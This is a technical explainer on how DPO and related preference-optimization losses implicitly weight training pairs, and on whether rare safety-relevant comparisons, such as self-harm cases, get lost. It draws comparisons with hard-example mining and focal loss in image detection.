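# Which training examples dominate preference optimization, and whether rare cases get lost

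## How a comparison becomes an update to the model

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. By this point the model has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Usually it has also learned to answer requests by imitating example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Imitation is limited because most open-ended requests have many acceptable answers, and people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Developers therefore collect many such judgements and adjust the model to favour the answers judged better.

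Some kinds of comparison are common in the data, while others, including many that matter for safety, are rare. The shape of the loss, the formula whose value training minimizes, determines how much weight each comparison gets, and nobody sets these weights by hand. Whether the rare comparisons affect the finished model depends partly on these weights and partly on how many comparisons of each kind there are.

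Preference optimization trains on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, either by a person or by another model. For UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in much of the research, GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. A widely used version of the dataset makes a pair from each set of four by marking the top-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026).

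"Chosen" thus means only that some judge ranked a response higher. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues ran a separate scoring model over four general datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), and it agreed with the recorded order in only 70–80% of pairs. The pair also doesn't record how close the judgment was. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that most datasets use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice.

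### From rewards to DPO

To learn from such pairs, a training method needs some link between a judgement and a number. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response y has a score, its reward r(y), and that the difference between two rewards fixes the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

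The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a response whose reward is 2 higher has a probability of about 0.88.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and it is often a language model with an extra output layer. Its loss on a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ is −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which is small when y⁺ scores well above y⁻. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that this is ordinary two-way classification, with the reward difference predicting which response won. Using a different classification loss gives a different training method. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward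 model scores highly.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of the older procedure: make the expected reward high, but subtract a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a frozen reference model. The reference model is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Write p(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and p₀(y) for the probability under the reference model, with the prompt left out of the notation. The best possible model for that goal has a known form:

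p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It depends on the prompt but not on the response, and it is far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z appears in both and cancels. The remaining expression contains only log-probabilities, which any language model can compute. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the reward difference with this expression, which removed the need for a reward model.

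DPO is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese and English reasoning model whose developers used supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, without reinforcement learning. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes building over 100,000 pairs for a DPO stage aimed at writing, instruction following and safety.

### The margin

The quantity that now stands in the place of the reward difference is the margin, m:

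m = β [ (log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)) − (log p(y⁻) − log p₀(y⁻)) ]

The margin m is β times how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(m).

The margin measures change since the start of training, so it can be positive while the model still finds the rejected response more probable. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The rejected response is about seven times as probable, so the pair is misranked. Training then raises the chosen response to −39 and leaves the other unchanged. With β = 0.1 the margin is now +0.1, and the pair is correctly ranked by DPO's measure, but the rejected response is still almost three times as probable. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the two measures separately. They consider the ranking by the model's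 own probabilities more important in practice, since users get text sampled from the model and not from its ratio to a reference.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) explains that changing β for a pair differs from multiplying that pair's loss by a constant, because β both scales the pair's gradient and changes how quickly the pair's weight shrinks as the model learns it. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO at several values of β and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's. The win rate, corrected for answer length, was 19.2% at β = 0.01 but only 6.6% at β = 0.8. Values of β are hard to compare across studies. Djuhera and colleagues, for example, mostly used β = 5, but in a version of DPO that normalizes log-probabilities by response length.

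### Weight times direction

Training proceeds by gradients. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each of the model's parameters, and an update moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. For a single pair the chain rule splits it into two factors:

gradient of the loss = −σ(−m) × ∇m, with ∇m = β (∇log p(y⁺) − ∇log p(y⁻))

The second factor, ∇m, is the direction in parameter space in which the chosen response gains on the rejected one. The first factor, σ(−m), is the pair's implicit weight, a single number that scales the step in that direction. It comes from the slope of the loss −log σ(m), which is −σ(−m).

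At the start of training, the model and its reference are normally identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of exactly one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) states. A misranked pair therefore gets no more weight than a correctly ranked one. As training continues, a pair loses weight if its margin grows and gains weight if its margin turns negative. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reference model as a "data weight adjuster", because the same trained model would give the same pairs different weights if its progress were measured against a different reference. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version of the method without the weight, the model degenerated.

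In practice the weights do not fall very far on average. When Qu and colleagues ran plain DPO on UltraFeedback, the average weight settled at about 0.34 for Llama 3 and 0.38 for Qwen3, another 8-billion-parameter model. A weight of 0.34 corresponds to a margin of about 0.65. At β = 0.01, even this small margin means that the gap in log-probability between the two responses has shifted by around 65, an enormous change in their relative probability.

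### What gives a group of pairs its influence

At each update, the training program averages the gradients of a batch of pairs, often 128. How much a group of pairs matters (all the pairs about code, say, or about suicide) depends on four things: how many pairs it has, their implicit weights, the lengths of their gradients, and whether their gradients point in the same direction as those of the other pairs. The group's gradient share is the product of the first three, using averages for the weights and lengths, divided by the total for all pairs. A group with 1% of the pairs, twice the usual weight and gradients of ordinary length has a share of about 2%.

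How often each comparison occurs in the data can by itself determine what DPO learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three possible responses and a model too simple to represent the true rewards exactly. Depending on the proportions of the three possible comparisons, DPO moves the model in the right direction, the wrong direction or perhaps not at all. The example assumes unlimited data, so collecting more pairs in the same proportions would not help.

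Length is the least visible of the four. Two pairs with the same weight can push the parameters by very different amounts, because the model's log-probabilities respond more strongly to parameter changes for some texts than for others. *ConfPO* (2025) reports that most gradients of single tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text, are short and a few are very long. The measurement covers only ten sentences and does not directly measure whole pairs. Still, lengths cannot be assumed to be equal, and they change during training. In Qu and colleagues' Llama 3 run, the average length of the batch gradient rose from about 30 in the first 83 updates to about 90 in the rest, while the weights were falling. Something other than the weights must have more than tripled, either the lengths of the individual gradients or how closely they pointed the same way.

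Agreement between directions matters because gradients are vectors, and opposed vectors cancel. The standard measure is the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree, negative when they conflict and zero when they have nothing to do with each other. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it to pick training pairs whose updates point towards a desired goal. It also gives the effect of one small update on the margin of any particular pair i:

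change in mᵢ ≈ (step size / batch size) × Σⱼ σ(−mⱼ) ⟨∇mⱼ, ∇mᵢ⟩

The sum runs over all pairs j in the batch. If pair i is in the batch itself, one of the 128 terms is its own and is always positive. The other 127 come from pairs that may have nothing to do with it, and together they can carry its margin up or down. (The formula holds for plain gradient descent. Real runs mostly use the optimizer AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter, so gradient shares are a guide to influence and not an exact account.)

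### Rare pairs and difficult pairs

Rarity and difficulty are separate properties, though people often mention them together. A pair is rare if its kind makes up a small part of the data, and difficult if the model has trouble learning it. A pair can have either property without the other.

| | Easy to learn | Difficult to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | A style preference: the chosen answer has clear paragraphs, the rejected one is a single block of text | Two long factual answers, alike except for one wrong date in the rejected one |
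| **Rare** | An open request for methods of self-harm: the chosen answer offers support, the rejected one gives instructions | A routine question about medicine doses with a faint hint of self-harm: both answers are polite and accurate, but only the chosen one picks up the hint |

Rarity affects how many pairs a kind of example contributes. Difficulty affects how much weight each pair gets, because a pair the model fails to learn keeps a low margin and so a high weight. Researchers do not agree on how to measure difficulty, and a difficulty label may not refer to the margin. In the annotations of Djuhera and colleagues, a language model rated how demanding each prompt was, from very easy to very hard, and rated most of them medium or hard. A hard mathematics problem can still make an easy pair if the rejected answer is obviously broken.

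In the same annotations, requests for information make up 49% of UltraFeedback and role play 1.5%, and a safety classifier rated 95–98% of the content of all the datasets in the study as safe. The common version of UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training pairs, so one pass in batches of 128 takes about 480 updates. An average batch has about 63 requests for information and two role-play prompts. A category with a 0.1% share has only 61 pairs in the whole dataset. If the order is random, roughly 420 of the 480 updates contain none of these pairs, and the rest usually contain just one, alongside 127 other pairs.

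Developers can correct for this by reweighting, which means multiplying the loss of some pairs by a chosen factor or sampling them more often. The LLM-jp-4 developers did this in supervised fine-tuning by repeating a small set of safety-related instructions sixteen times. Even then, the repeated instructions filled only 160 of the 82,615 blocks of training text, or about 0.2%.

Without such a correction, rarity can affect a pair's weight only indirectly, through the margin, because the loss −log σ(m) has no term for how many similar pairs exist. By the middle of training, thousands of similar pairs have raised the margin of a new pair of a common kind, so it arrives with a reduced weight. A rare pair may still have a weight near one half, or above it if the common pairs have pushed its margin below zero. This larger weight may partly compensate for rarity, but many DPO runs make a single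 pass through the data, so each pair supplies its own gradient only once, whatever its weight. If the model doesn't learn a pair from that one update, it doesn't see the pair again. The weight alone therefore doesn't settle whether the loss makes up for rarity, ignores it or makes it worse.

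## The weights built into DPO and other preference losses

DPO weights each pair by σ(−m). This is the slope of σ at m, σ(m)σ(−m), divided by σ(m) because the loss takes the logarithm of σ(m). Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(m) is the probability of the recorded judgement, so the weight is the probability of the opposite judgement and measures how wrong the current prediction is. The weight is 0.02 at m = 4 and 0.98 at m = −4, and it can never exceed 1.

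The reference model affects DPO's gradient only through this weight. Removing the weight therefore removes the reference model's influence, and nothing then stops training from lowering the probability of the rejected response indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without the weight, a baseline called unlikelihood, and its summaries of Reddit posts mostly repeated the word "when". They print only two such samples and attribute the failure to unconstrained minimization of likelihood. This is a reason to use a weight that eventually shrinks, but not a reason to prefer DPO's curve over others that also shrink.

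Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *KTO*, whose method learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. They trained the same model on UltraFeedback with KTO's usual weight and with a constant one. With the constant weight, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 6.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 53.5% to 42.0% on grade-school mathematics. It fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 57.3%, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

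### Weights under other losses

Tang and colleagues write a whole family of methods as f(m), where f is any suitable function that slopes downwards at m = 0. The implicit weight is then −f′(m), and it can be worked out for each loss:

| Loss | Method | f(m) | Weight | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | −log σ(m) | σ(−m) | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Squared | IPO | (m − 1)² | 2(1 − m) | 10 | 2 | −6 |
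| Hinge | SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below m = 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | none | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | 54.6 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Squared hinge | none | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2 max(0, 1 − m) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Savage | none | σ(−m)² | 2σ(−m)²σ(m) | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| KTO's loss | KTO | 1 − σ(m) | σ(m)σ(−m) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

KTO is outside the family because it doesn't use pairs. In its row, m is β times the gain in a desirable response's log-probability since the start of training, minus an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. For an undesirable response, m has the opposite sign. Weights can be compared only within a row, because doubling a loss doubles all its weights without changing which examples dominate.

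The losses differ most at m = −4, where training has moved a pair a long way in the wrong direction. The hinge loss gives such a pair the same weight as one that training has not yet moved. DPO gives it almost twice as much, the squared loss five times as much, and the exponential loss 54.6 times as much. The exponential loss would apply that weight equally to a neglected safety case, where it would be useful, and to a pair a rater mislabeled by accident, where it would be very harmful.

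Savage and KTO instead use bell-shaped weights, which fade for examples the model gets very wrong as well as for those it gets very right. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient tends to zero at both extremes, as long as the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They think this can help, since human feedback is noisy and an example that is hard to learn may be mislabeled. But they warn that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. When they replaced the bell-shaped weight with a DPO-like one, which stays high on hard examples, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6% to 43.2%. Ignoring the hardest examples therefore seems to have helped on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't include the rare cases where it might hurt.

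A pair at m = 4 is one the model has already learned. DPO's weight never quite reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing, though ever more slowly. The hinge losses stop increasing the margin at m = 1. The squared loss has a negative weight above m = 1, so its update pulls the margin back down. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses and a dataset in which the same one always wins. DPO keeps raising the winner's probability whatever the value of β, while the losses that stop or reverse keep the model closer to its reference.

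These differences had little effect on average quality. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with all six losses in their family over a range of β, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. Every loss had similar best results, though the β that produced them was about 1 for the two squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. But a change in one prompt out of a thousand would barely affect an average win rate over summaries, so the result doesn't show whether the shape of the loss matters for rare pairs.

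### Twenty rare pairs among a thousand

A small calculation shows how much the weight can do. Take 1,000 pairs, 980 of a common kind and 20 of a rare kind, with gradients of equal length. Suppose that training raises the margin of the common pairs while the rare pairs stay at m = 0, because nothing learned from the common pairs carries over to them. Under DPO the gradient shares are:

| Margin of the common pairs | Their weight | Gradient share of the rare pairs |
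|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 60% |

In the third row, the common pairs contribute a weight of 980 × 0.047, or about 46, and the rare pairs contribute 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is 18% of the total. The rare pairs contribute more than the common ones once the margin on the common pairs reaches about 4.6. So DPO compensates for rarity if the model learns the common pairs well enough.

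Most runs probably never get that far. With β = 0.01, a margin of 0.5 requires the gap in log-probability between the two responses to shift by 50, and a margin of 5 requires a shift of 500. Pan and colleagues searched for the best β for DPO on four models and found values between 0.005 and 0.05. Qu and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.34 for Llama 3, which also suggests that margins stay small. If the common pairs had that weight and the rare ones stayed at 0.5, the rare share would be 2.9%.

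The rare pairs' share of the gradient also has little room to grow. Each pair's weight starts at 0.5 and can never exceed 1, so it can at most double, however badly the model gets that pair wrong. While the common pairs are still near m = 0, the 20 rare pairs can supply at most 3.9% of the gradient, so early in training the gradient depends mainly on how common each kind of pair is. The usual learning-rate schedule makes this worse because its steps shrink as training goes on. By the time the weights have shifted towards the pairs that remain unlearned, each update changes the model less.

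Changing the loss would have little effect on this result. The next table repeats the calculation with the common pairs at m = 0.5 and the rare pairs at three possible margins.

| Loss | Rare pairs at 0 | Rare pairs at −0.5 | Rare pairs at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Logistic (DPO) | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Squared and squared hinge | 3.9% | 5.8% | 17% |
| Exponential | 3.3% | 5.3% | 65% |
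| Savage | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| KTO's curve | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

When the rare pairs have a margin of 0 or −0.5, every loss gives them between 2% and 6% of the weight. The losses differ clearly only when the rare pairs have a margin of −4, which at β = 0.01 would require a shift of 400 in the wrong direction. This comparison is rough because each loss works best at its own β, so the same margin represents different changes in the model. A larger β makes the weights respond to smaller shifts, but it also restrains the model more, and it lowered the win rate in tests by Qu and colleagues.

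The calculation also shows how the squared and hinge losses could help. Once all the common pairs reach m = 1, these losses give them zero weight, so the rare pairs supply the entire gradient. Under DPO, the rare pairs' share at that point is only 3.7%. In real data, some common pairs overshoot m = 1 while others lag behind, so common pairs keep contributing to the gradient under these losses too.

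### Unequal starting weights: SimPO and Pre-DPO

SimPO has no reference model, so its weights differ between pairs from the first update, whereas DPO's start out equal. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) scores a response by its average log-probability per token. If s is β times the amount by which the chosen response's average exceeds the rejected response's, the loss is −log σ(s − γ) and the weight is σ(γ − s).

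The constant γ is the target margin, and a pair's weight falls below one half only when the chosen response leads by more than γ. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a β between 2 and 2.5. This β is far above DPO's usual values because a per-token average is much smaller than a sum over a whole response. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, a pair whose rejected response is more probable by 0.4 per token starts with a weight of 0.90. The weight is 0.77 if the two responses are equally probable and 0.21 if the chosen one leads by 1 per token. From the start of training, SimPO thus gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong, although the weight still cannot exceed 1.

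A larger target γ makes the weights more alike. With γ = 0, a pair at s = 0 has 1.86 times the weight of a pair at s = 1. With γ = 1.2, the ratio is only 1.40, because both pairs are now short of the target. A high target therefore makes the outcome depend more on how often each kind of pair appears in the data.

Dividing by length affects the gradients as well as the weights. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes out SimPO's weight and notes the built-in factor of one over the response length. In DPO, a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can move the parameters more because it has more tokens, whereas SimPO uses the average.

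Meng and colleagues removed each part of SimPO in turn when training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% for full SimPO, 16.8% with γ = 0 and 11.9% without length normalization. DPO scored 15.1%. Without length normalization, the model scored the rejected response higher in training pairs where the chosen response was shorter. This failure came from how the loss treats length, not from the rarity of those pairs. Raising γ steadily increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but the win rate first rose and then fell.

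Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that without a target margin, a near-optimal loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. Their proof uses a pair of responses so similar that no model in the class can score them far apart. A model that gives both the same score then has almost the lowest loss possible, even though it hasn't learned which is better. This is a worst case, but it resembles difficult safety comparisons, such as two polite and accurate answers of which only one responds to a hint of self-harm.

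Mohri and Zhong also argue against using one margin for all pairs, because it forces the model to learn spurious differences between near-synonyms. Their method, SA-DPO, scales the margin with the distance in meaning between the two responses. They report a 58.5% win rate in head-to-head comparisons. This scaling makes sense for near-synonyms, but it would also give a small margin, and so a lower weight, to two answers that differ only in one vital warning, unless the distance measure reflected how much the warning matters.

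Pan and colleagues kept a reference model but changed which model filled that role. In their view, the usual reference does too little to shape the weights, because it starts every pair at 0.5. Their method, Pre-DPO, makes two passes. The first trains the model as usual, with DPO or SimPO. The second starts over from the original model and trains it on the same pairs with DPO, using the model from the first pass as the reference.

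A pair's starting weight in the second pass depends on the margin it reached in the first. If that margin was 2, the untrained model has a margin of −2 relative to the new reference (with the same β), and the pair starts with a weight of σ(2) = 0.88. If the first pass gave it a margin of −1, its starting weight is 0.27. Pre-DPO therefore puts more weight on pairs that the model can learn and less on those it failed to learn. Pan and colleagues intend this, and describe the favoured pairs as typically easier. FocalPO, another variant of DPO, also favours pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

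This reduces the 20 rare pairs' share of the total weight if the first pass missed them. Suppose the common pairs reached 0.5 in the first pass and the rare ones stayed at 0. At the start of the second pass, the common weight is 0.62 and the rare weight is 0.5, so the rare share drops from 2% to 1.6%. Pan and colleagues found that Pre-DPO generally works best with a larger β than DPO, which strengthens the effect. As β grows, the common weight approaches 1 and the rare share approaches 1%. A rare pair that the first pass learned would gain weight like any other.

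Pre-DPO works moderately well on general benchmarks. Across four models, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding technical prompts, by 2.6 points. In one of the eight Arena-Hard comparisons, the win rate fell from 33.1% to 32.6%. Extra computation does not explain the gain. On AlpacaEval 2, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct model scored 36.3% after one pass of ordinary DPO, 35.2% after two passes, and 39.3% with Pre-DPO.

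Pan and colleagues got less clear results in another test, which split UltraFeedback into two halves and compared reference models trained on the same half as the policy with reference models trained on the other half. On one half, the matching reference raised the win rate from 11.6% to 13.9%, and the other reference raised it to 12.9%. On the other half, the win rate was 14.1% with the matching reference and 13.9% with plain DPO. None of these experiments measured rare categories separately, so the predicted loss for those categories remains an inference from the formula.

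### Weights added by hand

Developers can also multiply each pair's loss by a weight they choose. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) computes this weight from the probabilities that the current model assigns to the two responses. Most preference datasets contain text written by other models, so WPO gives more weight to pairs that resemble the current model's own output, since training on these should do more to correct its mistakes.

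This factor does not depend directly on how rare an example is. A rare prompt with two typical answers would keep most of its weight. But a pair would lose weight, however important it was, if its rejected response was something the model would almost never write, such as detailed instructions for self-harm.

WPO also keeps DPO's dependence on β. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a speech generator with recordings of real speakers as the chosen responses, then measured the percentage of words that a speech recognition program got wrong. The untrained generator had an error rate of 3.87%. At β = 0.1, the rate was 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO. At β = 0.01, it rose to 29.78% and 25.57%, respectively. Two other methods, APO-zero and NCA, which act on the chosen and rejected responses separately, stayed between 3.67% and 3.77% at both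 values of β. This experiment covers one speech model and two values of β, so it is weak evidence about text. But it shows that a β that suits chat models can badly damage other models, and that weighting each pair, as WPO does, doesn't prevent this.

KTO uses explicit weights to address a shortage of examples, multiplying the loss on desirable and undesirable responses by separate constants. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting these so that the desirable examples have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. To test this, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and multiplied the loss on the remaining desirable examples by 13.33. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data.

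That correction is far larger than DPO's own weight could supply, and it worked here. But the case was easy because Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped the examples at random, which left a tenth that still covered the same topics. Twenty pairs about a rare kind of emergency may cover their subject much less well, and multiplying their loss adds no new information. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, the same researchers suggest setting the constants to give the undesirable examples more weight instead.

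### Imbalance within a pair

All the weights so far apply to a pair as a whole. Some researchers use the term "gradient imbalance" for a different problem, the balance between the chosen and the rejected response inside one pair. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, took the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities, p(y⁺) and p(y⁻), instead of the model's parameters. The slope for the chosen response divided by the slope for the rejected one has size

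p(y⁻) / p(y⁺)

which falls below 1 as soon as the chosen response is the more probable of the two. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, give an example in which the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02. The slope for the chosen response is then only a fifth of the other. They conclude that DPO mainly teaches a model to avoid bad answers and does less to make it produce good ones.

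The ratio is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, because training changes probabilities only indirectly, through the parameters. The two responses have equal and opposite coefficients in terms of log-probabilities, as Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge. If an update raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.1 and lowers that of the rejected one by 0.1, the chosen response's probability goes from 0.10 to about 0.111 and the rejected one's from 0.02 to about 0.018. The chosen response gains over five times as much probability as the rejected one loses, the reverse of what one would expect from the ratio of slopes.

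Real updates are more complicated because the two responses share parameters with each other and with everything else the model might write. To make their analysis tractable, Ma and colleagues assume that the gradients of different responses have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles, which leaves out much of this interaction. The speech experiment provides better evidence of a problem with chosen responses. Vu and colleagues checked a fixed set of real speakers' recordings before and after training, and none became more probable under DPO or WPO, even though recordings of that kind were the chosen responses. This effect is called likelihood displacement. The margin can still grow if the likelihood of the rejected response falls further. Vu and colleagues caution that a falling likelihood does not by itself make the generated speech worse.

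To correct this, AdaDPO gives the chosen response a larger β than the rejected one. The exact rule multiplies β by the ratio of the two probabilities, which would be 5 in the example above. A variant also divides out the reference model's probabilities. In practice, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues use a per-token version and cap the factor at 2, because the exact rule was less stable on long responses. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with 16 combinations of β and learning rate. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 looks real but small. AdaDPO had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO in 13 of the 16 combinations, and its best result was 48.3% against 46.4% for DPO. The gain did not extend to Arena-Hard, where DPO's best result was slightly higher, 42.9% against 41.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

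Correcting this imbalance does little for rare pairs as a group, because the larger β applies to common and rare pairs by the same rule. The correction can still change the effect of a rare pair's small share of the gradient. In a comparison about self-harm, an update could widen the margin mainly by making the harmful answer less probable, or it could also make the supportive answer more probable. If the model was already unlikely to give the harmful answer, only raising the probability of the supportive answer would noticeably change what a user reads.

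## What image classifiers showed about hard and rare examples

Computer vision researchers worked on rare and difficult examples years before preference optimization existed, and preference researchers have borrowed several reweighting methods from them. The vision results are also easier to check, because researchers can measure a model's accuracy on a rare category directly with a labeled test set.

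The imbalance is most extreme in object detection, where a model finds and names the objects in a picture by classifying many overlapping regions as a kind of object or as background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) puts the imbalance as high as 100,000 background regions per object for detectors that slide a window across the whole picture. Detectors that first narrow the search to likely regions may still face 70 per object. Most background regions, such as sky or grass, are easy to recognize, but a few are hard because they look like objects.

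### Training only on the hardest regions

The traditional remedy dates from face detection in the 1990s. Researchers trained a detector, ran it on more pictures, added its false alarms to the training set and trained again. This is too slow for deep networks, which need hundreds of thousands of small updates.

Online hard example mining selects training examples within each update. It takes two images with about 4,000 regions between them and computes the loss on every region. It drops any region that largely overlaps one with a higher loss, so that the same mistake doesn't count several times. It then updates the network on only the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss.

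Earlier detectors kept a fixed ratio of one object region to three background regions in each batch. Shrivastava and colleagues removed this rule, arguing that if training neglected a class, its loss would rise until its regions entered the batch. DPO's implicit weight follows the same principle much more weakly, because it can at most double from its starting value.

Hard example mining raised the mean average precision from 67.2% to 69.9% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard detection benchmark, and from 19.7% to 22.6% on COCO. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether the selection was necessary, given that easy regions have a low loss and contribute little gradient anyway. When they trained on all the regions, with a larger batch and a retuned learning rate, the VOC score was 68.7%. The weighting built into the ordinary loss therefore accounted for a little over half of the gain on VOC.

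Focusing on the hardest examples helped some categories and hurt others, so an average gain can hide losses. Precision rose from 37.8% to 46.5% for bottles and from 42.2% to 47.9% for chairs, but fell from 74.6% to 71.2% for airplanes and from 68.7% to 66.2% for sofas.

### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, worked on a faster kind of detector that classifies about 100,000 locations in every picture. They kept all the locations in training but shrank the loss on the easy ones. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the ordinary loss is −log p, and focal loss is

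−(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss. With γ = 2, the value that worked best, the loss is a hundred times smaller than the ordinary loss when the model gives the correct label a probability of p = 0.9, and about a thousand times smaller at p = 0.968. When p is below 0.5, the loss shrinks by a factor of four at most.

The gradient shrinks less than the loss, because the factor (1 − p)^γ also changes with p and adds a term of its own. The formula that Lin and colleagues give for the derivative yields these weights:

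| p | Weight under the ordinary loss | Weight under focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

At p = 0.9 the weight falls about 35-fold, which is still enough to change which examples dominate. Suppose a picture has one object at p = 0.1 and 1,000 background locations at p = 0.9, all with gradients of equal length. The object's share of the gradient is 0.9% under the ordinary loss and 28% under focal loss.

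DPO uses the ordinary loss with p = σ(m), so the middle column of the table also gives DPO's implicit weights. Qu and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.34, which corresponds to p = 0.66. The earlier example had 20 rare pairs among 1,000. If the common pairs are at this average and the rare ones are still at p = 0.5, focal loss would raise the rare pairs' share from 2.9% to 5.6%. The effect is much smaller than in detection because the model has not learned the common pairs nearly as well as a detector learns to recognize sky.

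Lin and colleagues found that the exact formula for focal loss hardly matters. In one variant, they multiplied the model's score by four before applying the ordinary loss, and the detector did almost as well as with focal loss. DPO already multiplies the score by β, so a larger β would concentrate training on pairs the model hasn't learned, much as focal loss does.

Focal loss worked better than weighting examples by class. Average precision on COCO was 30.2% with the ordinary loss. The best fixed weighting, which gave objects three times the weight of background, raised it to 31.1%. A weighting of 999 to one, which would roughly offset an imbalance of 1,000 to one, lowered it to 25.1%. Focal loss reached 34.0%, and its best setting gave objects only a third of the weight of background. In this task, correcting for difficulty helped far more than correcting for rarity, and fully correcting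 for rarity made the results worse. With a larger network, focal loss also beat online hard example mining, by 36.0% to 32.8%.

The model's initial predictions also mattered. Lin and colleagues' first attempt with the ordinary loss failed because the untrained model gave every location even odds of containing an object, and the loss from the background overwhelmed training. They fixed this by setting the initial probability to 1%. DPO also starts every pair at even odds, but this doesn't make its training collapse.

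Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss. A robust loss reduces the weight of the largest errors, on the assumption that they are outliers, while focal loss reduces the weight of the smallest. KTO's bell-shaped weighting does both. Which approach is better depends on whether the largest errors are neglected cases or wrong labels. People usually agree on whether a picture contains a chair but often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a high loss on a preference pair is weaker evidence that the model is wrong. FocalPO adapts focal loss to preference pairs but reduces the weight of the largest errors instead of the smallest.

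### Weights for rare classes and groups

Other methods correct for rarity directly. Their general form is importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines as multiplying each example's loss by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If questions about self-harm make up 0.1% of the training data but 1% of real requests, each one gets a weight of about 10. The weighted training loss then matches, on average, the loss the model would have in use.

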